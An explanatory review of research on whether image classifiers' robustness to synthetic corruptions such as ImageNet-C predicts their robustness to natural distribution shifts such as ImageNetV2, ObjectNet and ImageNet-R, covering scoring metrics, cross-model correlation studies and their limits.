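# Whether robustness to synthetic image corruptions predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts

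## The two kinds of test and how robustness is scored

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne". Developers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs, then measure its accuracy on other photographs from the same collection. In use, it receives photographs taken with other cameras, in other weather or in other decades, and its accuracy usually falls. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust to the extent that it stays accurate under the shift.

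Robustness tests use either synthetic or natural shifts. For a synthetic shift, researchers alter existing test images with software, for example by adding noise or simulated fog. For a natural shift, they use unaltered images that were taken or collected differently from the training images. Synthetic tests take little work and can be made from any set of images, and researchers know exactly what changed. Natural tests require people to find, label and check thousands of new images, and even then nobody can list everything that differs. If robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones, synthetic tests could replace natural tests, and developers could trust a training method that did well on noise and blur.

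Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million web images that paid online workers sorted into roughly 21,800 categories. Researchers usually work with a subset of 1,000 categories, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most papers test on the validation images instead of the official test set. The usual reference points are AlexNet, whose 2012 contest win set off the deep learning boom, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is a common starting point for robustness experiments. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of the validation images correctly, and ResNet-50 about 76%.

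An answer counts as right only if the model's first choice matches the image's single recorded label. Many photographs show more than one thing, so a valid answer can be scored as wrong. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues had people recheck the labels, which produced 57,553 valid labels for 46,837 of the images and none for the other 3,163.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

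The standard corruption suite is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran the validation images through 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
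- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added variation within a severity, so that every image gets its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also carries a little compression damage. This compression can noticeably change a model's accuracy, so when Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they ran most corruptions both from the saved files and freshly in memory.

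Researchers may train a model on any data, including images with other distortions such as uniform noise, but not on the suite's 15 corruptions. This rule was meant to make the suite test how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen before, as people handle a new Instagram filter. Because the corruptions are many and varied, Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that improvements on the suite "should indicate general robustness gains". Later studies dispute how far those gains extend.

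The score starts from error rates, so lower is better. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores exactly 100. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others; fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. The choice of AlexNet is arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, and that one with 100% error would make the score a plain average of error rates. Because of the division, reducing a model's error rate by one percentage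 point lowers its mCE more on a corruption where AlexNet's error was fairly low than on one where it was high.

The mean can cover wide variation between corruptions. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. SqueezeNet is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but has a worse mCE, at 104.4, and about half of the excess over AlexNet comes from JPEG compression alone.

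A model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images tends to make fewer on corrupted ones too, so a better mCE can partly reflect higher clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error before the division. By that measure, robustness had if anything declined between AlexNet and ResNet, despite the large improvement in mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that different groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small differences in mCE between papers may mean little.

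### The natural test sets

**ImageNetV2** is the mildest of the natural shifts, at least by design. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate the original test set as closely as possible. They drew candidate images from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave the same labelling job to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each image they recorded a selection frequency, the fraction of workers who agreed that it showed the given class. They picked ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the distribution of selection frequencies matched that of the original test set.

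Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval with 10,000 images is about one point either way. Years of tuning against the old test images does not seem to be the cause either, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The order of the models hardly changed, and the relation between old and new accuracy is close to linear: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

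For **ObjectNet**, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected images with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, so that a model cannot rely on, for example, an object's usual setting. *ObjectNet* reports that performance falls by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks. Only 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's, and comparisons use those. Ali Borji later pointed out possible problems with the labels that would inflate the drop, but Taori and colleagues note that Borji still found a substantial drop after accounting for them.

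**ImageNet-R** consists of renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 of them for 200 ImageNet classes, mostly through Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, with mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and one incorrectly collected class removed. ImageNet's original instructions asked for photographs only, so a model trained on it should have seen few renditions. On these 200 classes, ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of renditions.

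**ImageNet-Sketch** is similar to ImageNet-R but narrower, since it contains only sketches. It has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so researchers can compare accuracy across all of them.

**ImageNet-A** is a different kind of test set because a model was used to choose its images. It contains labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 got wrong. This filter affects every later measurement. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, with 200 classes), while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The images were hard for one particular network, and newer networks closed the gap quickly, so a low score is weak evidence of how a model would do on hard images in general.

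The **video-frame sets**, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, come from video clips that human reviewers checked frame by frame. The first test takes a single "anchor" frame from each clip and compares accuracy on those frames with accuracy on ImageNet. The second takes up to 20 similar frames around the anchor and counts the clip as a failure if the model gets any of them wrong. This second test comes closest to a synthetic perturbation, since neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person. Both sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 anchor images, and use broad classes (30 and 24). YTBB-Robust's categories also fit ImageNet's poorly, which makes its results noisier.

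### How much of the ImageNetV2 drop is real

Many studies rely on ImageNetV2, but the 11-to-14-point drop in accuracy on it is partly a result of how Recht and colleagues built the set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching of selection frequencies.

They explain it with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, their results match those of the rigged coins. When you flip them again, they land heads about half the time. The photographs had a similar problem, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter and the new Flickr candidates had not, so a high estimate for a new candidate was more likely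 to be due to luck. Matching images on these estimates therefore let in new images that were harder than their ImageNet counterparts.

A simple model gives a feel for the size of this. Suppose that the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and that *n* workers judge each image. The replica's true frequencies then follow the mixture

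$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29% of the mixture is unfiltered Flickr, and only an infinite number of workers would remove the bias.

Engstrom and colleagues then remeasured selection frequency with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the replicas 80.7%, whereas the first measurement had put the replicas two points ahead. Reweighting the replica with the new measurements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two alternative corrections for the remaining noise gave gaps of 4.6 points and 3.6 ± 1.5 points. They also found the effect in Recht and colleagues' own data. Using five workers' votes instead of ten widened the gap from 12 points to 14, as it should if their explanation is right.

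Another criticism concerns images with several valid labels. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated that such images make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 and 16% of the original. When they accepted any valid label, 78 of their 315 models showed a gap below one point, though others still lost as much as 11. The threefold difference is somewhat suspect because the labels come from two separate relabelling projects, and a project that adds labels more freely will find more multi-label images. An earlier hand count of 1,000 images from each set, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, found 34.4% in ImageNetV2 and 30.0% in the original.

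In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five human labellers and tested them on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using labels that allowed for several right answers. The humans did equally well on both sets, but every model did worse on ImageNetV2. So some of the drop is due to the models, though probably much less than 11 points.

For prediction, the size of the average drop matters less than whether some models lose less accuracy than others that have the same clean accuracy. A bias that makes the images harder for every model should leave most of those differences in place. The bias does suggest that ImageNetV2 is a mild shift towards slightly harder photographs, so a method that has no effect on ImageNetV2 might still help with sketches.

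### Three scores for one model

Taori and colleagues use an example to show why raw accuracy under a shift is an awkward measure of robustness. One model classifies 80% of clean images and 75% of shifted images correctly, while another classifies 90% and 76% correctly. Anyone who simply wants the most correct answers on the shifted images should pick the second model, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 points for the first.

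The **accuracy drop** is that loss, calculated as clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. It is 5 points for the first model and 14 for the second. Some papers call it residual robustness. When the shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, clean accuracy should be measured on the same classes. The drop is easy to compute, but it can change with clean accuracy even without any attempt to improve robustness. For example, more accurate models have slightly smaller drops on ImageNetV2.

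**Effective robustness** corrects for this by asking how a model compares with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy. Write acc₁ for clean accuracy and acc₂ for accuracy under the shift. Then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose clean accuracy is x. To find β, Taori and colleagues take only standard models, those trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special attention to robustness. They convert both accuracies with the logit function, ln(x/(1−x)), fit a straight line, and read expected accuracies off it. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 95% to 96% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. They chose it because the lines fitted best that way. For ImageNet-A, with its sharp bend at ResNet-50, one line will not do, and they fit the two sides separately.

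Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 can serve as a rough β for the two models in the example. It predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% clean accuracy, so the first model's effective robustness is about +6.4 points. For 90% it predicts 79.7%, so the second model's is −3.7. The second figure is uncertain because the line was fitted to models with at most 83% clean accuracy. A logit line through only AlexNet and the best model in that study gives almost the same prediction at 80% but 82.0% at 90%, which changes the second model's score to −6.0. The most accurate models often lie at or past the end of the range that standard models cover, where effective robustness depends partly on the shape of the curve.

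**Relative robustness** compares a model with itself. If f′ is the model f after some robustness intervention, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

It guards against interventions that look good only because they made the model worse at everything. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R, adversarial training, which means training on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors, cut ResNet-50's accuracy drop from 56.0 points to 43.5. It also cut accuracy on the renditions themselves from 36.1% to 31.4%, a relative robustness of −4.7. The drop shrank because clean accuracy fell even further. Taori and colleagues accordingly want a useful intervention to have both ρ and τ above zero. (Despite the name, Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE is a relative of the accuracy drop and has little to do with τ.)

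### What "predicts" can mean

Studies of many models usually report a Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line when each model's score on one test is plotted against its score on another. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

A high r supports the claim that corruption scores predict how models rank on natural shifts. That would help someone choosing among existing models. But the rankings can agree simply because more accurate models tend to do better on both tests, even if the corruption scores add no information beyond clean accuracy. A stricter claim is that corruption scores predict effective robustness, meaning how much better a model does on natural shifts than its clean accuracy would suggest. A study's answer depends heavily on which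 claim it tests.

The other meaning is that making a model more robust to corruptions will also make it more robust to natural shifts. Developers need this to be true when they use a corruption suite to decide how to train a model, but a correlation across models cannot establish it.

Training can make a model robust to a synthetic corruption while barely improving its robustness across video frames. Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions, such as altered brightness and saturation, and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on images with altered saturation. It lost only 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for a baseline model. Across video frames, however, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline.

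Conversely, a change in training might help a given network on both corruptions and natural shifts, yet leave no visible trend in a scatter plot of models that also differ in architecture, size and training data. A weak correlation across models is therefore poor evidence that a particular intervention doesn't help. Testing the intervention requires training the same network with and without it.

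## Comparisons across many trained models

The simplest way to look for a relation is to test existing models on both kinds of shift and compare their scores. Taori and colleagues did this on the largest scale, running 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions for a total of about a billion predictions. They concluded that there is "often little to no transfer of robustness" from the synthetic shifts then in use to natural ones.

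### 204 models under 213 conditions

The standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family that was among the most accurate in 2020. Another 86 models have a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, data augmentation or anti-aliasing (an architectural change that smooths a network's internal signals before shrinking them). The remaining 30 are extra-data models, trained on data such as a billion Instagram images or Google's private collection of 300 million. The main text counts 78 standard models, but the appendix labels 88 as standard, which matches the total of 204.

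Most of the 213 conditions are corruptions at various severities. Taori and colleagues count 38 corruptions, but these cover only 20 distinct kinds, because most appear in both a stored and a freshly computed version. They include everything in ImageNet-C and a few extras such as spatter and greyscale. The other synthetic shifts are a set of photographs altered by style transfer and four settings of an adversarial attack, which computes a small harmful perturbation for each image and model.

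To test whether corruption scores carry information beyond clean accuracy, they calculated every model's effective robustness to each synthetic and natural shift, using a separate line for each shift. They then excluded the standard models and correlated effective robustness under the synthetic shift with effective robustness under the natural one across the remaining 116.

The method depends on the lines fitting well, and they mostly do. Among standard models, clean accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on YTBB-Robust.

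The table below gives the correlations for the average of all corruptions, then for the least and most predictive single corruption.

| Natural test | Average of corruptions | Lowest single corruption | Highest single corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.06 (impulse noise) | 0.56 (brightness) |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.14 (shot noise) | 0.48 (brightness) |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | −0.04 (fog) | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) |
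| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | −0.07 (fog) | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | −0.64 (fog) | 0.80 (JPEG compression, spatter) |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | −0.60 (fog) | 0.66 (spatter, speckle noise) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.15 (elastic stretching) | 0.16 (brightness) |

The first four averages come from Taori and colleagues' scatter plots, and everything else comes from their full appendix table. In that table, the same four averages are 0.25, 0.06, 0.60 and 0.50. Taori and colleagues do not explain the differences, which are too small to matter.

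With an r of 0.24, effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It accounts for essentially none on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Robustness to adversarial attacks is no better a predictor, with an r of −0.05 on ImageNetV2.

The video anchor frames are the exception. A conference reviewer of the paper asked Taori and colleagues why, and they left the question open. The best single predictors for these frames are Gaussian blur, defocus blur and pixelation, which all remove fine detail. Frames from compressed video often lack fine detail too, so these corruptions may resemble this shift more than they resemble the other shifts.

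Single corruptions can predict robustness much better than the average does. Brightness has a correlation of 0.56 on ImageNetV2, which is too high to result from choosing the best of 38 candidates by chance. With 116 independent models and no real relation, the best would rarely exceed 0.3. But a model can do well on brightness for reasons unrelated to brightness. A network trained on brightened images has an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, barely different from the −0.36 of the same network with ordinary training. Models trained on extra data may produce much of the correlation, since large, varied datasets contain more kinds of lighting and more variety in other respects too.

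Models that are unusually robust to simulated fog do unusually badly when a neighbouring video frame replaces the anchor frame, whereas robustness to JPEG compression has a strong positive correlation with robustness to this frame change. Adversarially trained models probably cause both results. They are very stable across neighbouring frames, but Taori and colleagues found that they lose robustness to contrast changes, which, like fog, alter large areas of an image. The average correlation of 0.65 does not show these differences between corruptions.

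### Renditions, and a split between groups of models

After ImageNet-R appeared in 2020, Taori and colleagues added it to their collection of tests. Across all the models with interventions or extra data, the correlation (r) between robustness to corruptions and robustness to the renditions in ImageNet-R is 0.35, which accounts for 12% of the variation. Among models with an intervention other than adversarial training, r is 0.76, which accounts for 58%.

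This seems to be because different groups of models do well on renditions in different ways. Some models trained on extra data gain up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which may just be because their training images contain more paintings and cartoons, while others gain nothing. One adversarially trained model gains 22.7 points. The best data-augmentation model, which combines DeepAugment and AugMix, gains 11.2 points on renditions and 13.2 on corruptions. Within the augmentation group, models that are more robust to corruptions tend to be more robust to renditions, but models from different groups can have the same corruption score and very different results on renditions.

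A corruption suite may therefore help researchers choose between two augmentation methods when the target is renditions, even if it doesn't help them choose between augmentation and a larger training set. The suite's designers hoped it would be useful more broadly.

The 0.76 correlation deserves some caution because Taori and colleagues picked out this group after noticing a trend in the plot, and a few models at the top of both scales can produce a high correlation in a small group. The correlation also does not carry over to other natural shifts. They report that DeepAugment gives no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

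### Could noise or a narrow range explain the weak correlation?

Effective robustness varies little between models on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has an effective robustness of 2.09 points, and hardly any other model is as far as 2 points from the line. The test has only 10,000 images, so an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of about half a point. If most of the differences between models came from sampling error, r would be low even if the two kinds of robustness were closely related.

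Sampling error affects the comparison less than that standard error suggests, because all the models are tested on the same images. If the sample contains many hard photographs, every model loses accuracy and the line moves down too. The remaining error comes from images that happen to favor one model over others of the same accuracy. Let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of two equally accurate models gets right. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then $\sqrt{d/10{,}000}$. With $d$ at 20%, that is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.67 if each model had its own random sample. For one model against a line fitted to many models, it falls to about 0.32.

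The published scores allow a check that doesn't depend on guessing $d$. In Taori and colleagues' list, the standard models have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points around the ImageNetV2 line, and the other models have one of about 0.7. Suppose that the whole 0.4 is noise. This is pessimistic, since some architectures may really be more robust than others. Noise in one of two scores shrinks their correlation according to

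$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

With these figures the square root is about 0.82, so the observed correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.29. Raising the noise to the full half point gives 0.34. Noise would have to make up 91% of the variance to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.24, which is far more than is possible with these scores. Noise in the corruption scores can't change this result much, because each score is an average over many corrupted copies of a test set five times as large.

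Even without noise, a narrow range of natural robustness among public models could hide a relation with corruption robustness. The models do vary widely in corruption robustness, though. Excluding adversarially trained models with low clean accuracy, the three highest effective robustness scores that Taori and colleagues report for ImageNet-C are 14.2, 13.3 and 13.2 points. The same three models score −0.08, 0.05 and 0.25 on ImageNetV2. If each point gained on corruptions came with even a quarter of a point on ImageNetV2, all three would score above 3 there. The narrow range on ImageNetV2 is therefore partly a finding itself, because large gains on corruptions came with almost no change there.

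ImageNetV2 leaves limited room for improvement because, as Engstrom and colleagues found, much of the average drop comes from harder images, and no robustness intervention can recover that part. A reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper made a similar complaint and argued that ObjectNet should have been the main example. The reviewer softened the criticism after learning that people do equally well on the original ImageNet images and the new ones, but still preferred ObjectNet. Using ObjectNet would have strengthened the paper's conclusion. Its drop is much larger than ImageNetV2's, which gives a robust model plenty of room to stand out, yet the correlation with corruption robustness is −0.01 and would stay close to zero after correcting for noise.

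### Later comparisons

Djolonga and colleagues published a smaller comparison at about the same time. They tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and focused more on transfer learning, which means adapting a trained network to a new task. Taori and colleagues considered the two studies' conclusions similar. According to the reviewer who preferred ObjectNet, Djolonga and colleagues also found that ObjectNet was the test least correlated with the others.

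Both collections predate vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. OpenAI trained the best known of these, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by choosing the class name that best matches each image. Miller, Taori and colleagues added two CLIP models to the earlier collection for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), and both were well above the line on every natural shift.

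They also added much simpler methods, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. These partly test a reviewer's doubt that a fitted line was the best way to correct for clean accuracy, because the line was fitted only to neural networks. The new low-accuracy models fell close to the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the ImageNet-Vid anchor frames, but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or the YTBB anchor frames. Effective robustness is therefore less trustworthy for weak models on those last three tests.

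In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared these newer models on synthetic shifts as well. They scored each model by the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps under a shift. The table shows six of their models, including a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

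| Model | Clean accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, synthetic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent (extra data) | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L/16 (extra data) | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with added noise | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% |

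The larger CLIP model keeps far more of its accuracy on natural shifts than the ViT-L/16 does, but slightly less on synthetic ones. The smaller CLIP model and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 have almost opposite strengths, so choosing between them by the synthetic column alone would mean picking the one that is less robust to natural shifts.

Among the eight models in the full table that have both scores and no language training, the correlation (r) is about 0.85. Adding the eight vision-language models that have both scores lowers it to about 0.52. The 0.85 is not strong evidence in favor of synthetic tests, because models with higher clean accuracy tend to keep a larger share of it under both kinds of shift. But the drop to 0.52 shows that adding one new kind of model can weaken a correlation that had looked reliable.

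Feuer and colleagues count a model as robust if it has at least 75% clean accuracy and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Three vision-language models met this standard on natural shifts and none met it on synthetic ones. They therefore suggested that synthetic robustness may be the harder problem. This comparison means little, because raising the severity makes any corruption suite harder. Two of the three models also had no published results on the synthetic tests.

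In *Beyond Accuracy*, the largest of the later comparisons, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 models, including many transformers and some models published as late as 2024. Their corruption score is average accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. They calculate a second score, for robustness to changes of domain, in the same way from five test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet, edge drawings and silhouettes. This second score is an imperfect measure of robustness to natural shifts because Stylized-ImageNet is synthetic, edge drawings and silhouettes look very unlike photographs, and the test sets don't include the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

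Hesse and colleagues made ten comparisons between matched groups of models, such as convolutional networks against transformers of similar size. In five of the ten, the corruption and domain scores moved in the same direction:

- Transformers beat convolutional networks on corruptions (0.69 against 0.62) and on domain changes (0.62 against 0.54).
- Transformers trained on the full ImageNet database beat those trained on the usual 1,000 classes, by 0.75 to 0.69 and 0.69 to 0.61.
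- Networks that first learned from unlabelled images, and then trained fully on ImageNet, beat ordinary ones by 0.73 to 0.67 and 0.73 to 0.58.
- Networks with B-cos layers, a design meant to make decisions easier to interpret, did worse on both.
- So did networks trained with three recipes known as A1, A2 and A3. These kept only 4 to 6% of their accuracy under corruptions, an oddly low figure for models with about 80% clean accuracy.

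The corruption and domain scores moved in opposite directions for adversarial training, vision-language models, and networks pretrained on unlabelled images with only a final layer trained on ImageNet. In the other two comparisons, only the corruption score changed. Several of these differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but the difference for vision-language models is large enough. Their domain score is 1.00, compared with 0.56 for similar standard networks, and their corruption score is 0.60, compared with 0.62.

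Part of that contrast comes from dividing by clean accuracy. The vision-language models were not trained on ImageNet, so they have less of an advantage on its photographs to lose when the data change. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy removes this effect. The vision-language models' clean accuracy of 74% and domain score of 1.00 imply about 74% accuracy on the shifted sets, still far above the roughly 45% implied by the standard networks' 81% and 0.56. On corruptions, the same calculation puts the vision-language models slightly behind, at 44% compared with 50%.

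Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities they measured improve together. This is compatible with the weak correlations from 2020, because dividing scores by clean accuracy does not remove its influence. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50, with 76% clean accuracy, scores 0.51 on corruptions and 0.50 on domain changes, while EVA02-B/14, a transformer with 88%, scores 0.81 and 0.86. Neither Hesse and colleagues nor Feuer and colleagues correlated effective robustness on the two kinds of shift, so none of these studies directly repeats the 2020 calculation with newer models. The newer data do agree with its main finding that models can become much more robust to natural shifts without becoming more robust to corruptions.

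Models also rank differently on different natural shifts, which limits how well any single score could predict performance on all of them. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested twelve ResNet-50s that had learned their features from unlabelled images by different methods. DINO came first on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but seventh on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions, and eighth on ImageNet-Sketch. MoCo came third on ImageNet but first on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation is 0.98 between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.57 between ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. A synthetic test that perfectly predicted the ImageNet-R ranking would therefore predict the ImageNetV2 ranking only moderately well.

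### The limits of a collection of public models

Taori and colleagues mostly tested models that other researchers had released, not a random sample, and researchers release models in families. Of their 86 models with interventions, 27 are anti-aliased versions of nine networks, and another nine are EfficientNets of different sizes trained with the same adversarial method. If all 116 models in the correlation were independent, the 95% confidence interval around r = 0.24 would run from about 0.06 to 0.40, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of them are closely related.

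Another 14 are ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues themselves trained on particular corruptions, most of which ImageNet-C's rules prohibit for training. Including such models probably makes corruption scores look less informative than they are among models that followed the rules.

Taori and colleagues also chose their natural tests for convenience, using shifts that were already common in the literature. None of these isolates bad weather, darkness or camera blur, and reviewers had removed very blurry frames from the two video sets. A corruption suite with four kinds of blur and four kinds of weather might predict robustness to real blur and weather better than it predicts robustness to new viewpoints or a new sample of Flickr images.

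A correlation across a collection of models is good evidence for choosing among those models. Someone looking for a robust ImageNet model in 2020 would have learned a great deal from clean accuracy and, for most natural shifts, little more from the average corruption score. The result could differ for another collection, as it does on ImageNet-R when adversarially trained models and models trained on extra data are excluded.

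The correlation is much weaker evidence about what an intervention does. The three models with 13 to 14 points of effective robustness to corruptions are close to the ImageNetV2 line, while their ordinary counterparts are slightly below it, at −0.77, −0.36 and −0.34. The three models therefore have 0.4 to 0.7 points more effective robustness on ImageNetV2 than their counterparts, a difference that comparing them only with the line would miss. It is hard to tell whether these gains are real, because five ResNet-50s in the same list with ordinary training and no intervention range from −0.77 to +0.31.

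## Studies that report high correlations, and what their scores measure

In 2021 a team from Grenoble tested 21 models and reported a correlation (r) of 0.857 between robustness to ImageNet-C and robustness to ImageNetV2, much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found in their 204-model study. The figures differ partly because the two teams scored robustness differently. The Grenoble team used the accuracy drop, which still varies with clean accuracy, while Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which is meant to remove that influence.

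### Which corruptions overlap

Researchers choose the corruptions for a suite more or less arbitrarily. To address this problem, the Grenoble team's first paper, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), proposed a score that measures whether two corruptions test the same thing. The overlapping score is high if training a network on either corruption also protects it against the other.

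The calculation needs three copies of the same network. One copy, $m_1$, trains partly on images with corruption $c_1$. Another, $m_2$, trains partly on images with $c_2$, and the standard copy trains only on clean images. Write $R^{m}_{c}$ for the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. The overlapping score is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

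Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. For example, a standard network might keep 50% of its accuracy under blur, while training on blur raises this to 90% and training on noise raises it to 70%. Training on noise then gives half the benefit of training on blur, so the first fraction is 0.5. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.4, the score is 0.45. A corruption has a score of 1 with itself, and two corruptions have a score of 0 if training on either one doesn't improve robustness to the other.

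Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlap strongly with each other. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlap considerably.

An average over ImageNet-C therefore counts robustness to damaged texture several times. To test whether this matters in practice, the team split the suite into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They then compared four ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained for robustness with an ordinary ResNet-50. The four networks lowered the average corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the first group, but by only 5 to 10 on the second.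 The improvement was most uneven for ANT3x3, which was trained on specially chosen noise. Its error fell by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

Laugros and colleagues blame the suite's imbalance, because the developers of three of the four methods had used ImageNet-C to judge their progress. That is plausible, but training for damaged texture may also be easier than training for changes in brightness or contrast.

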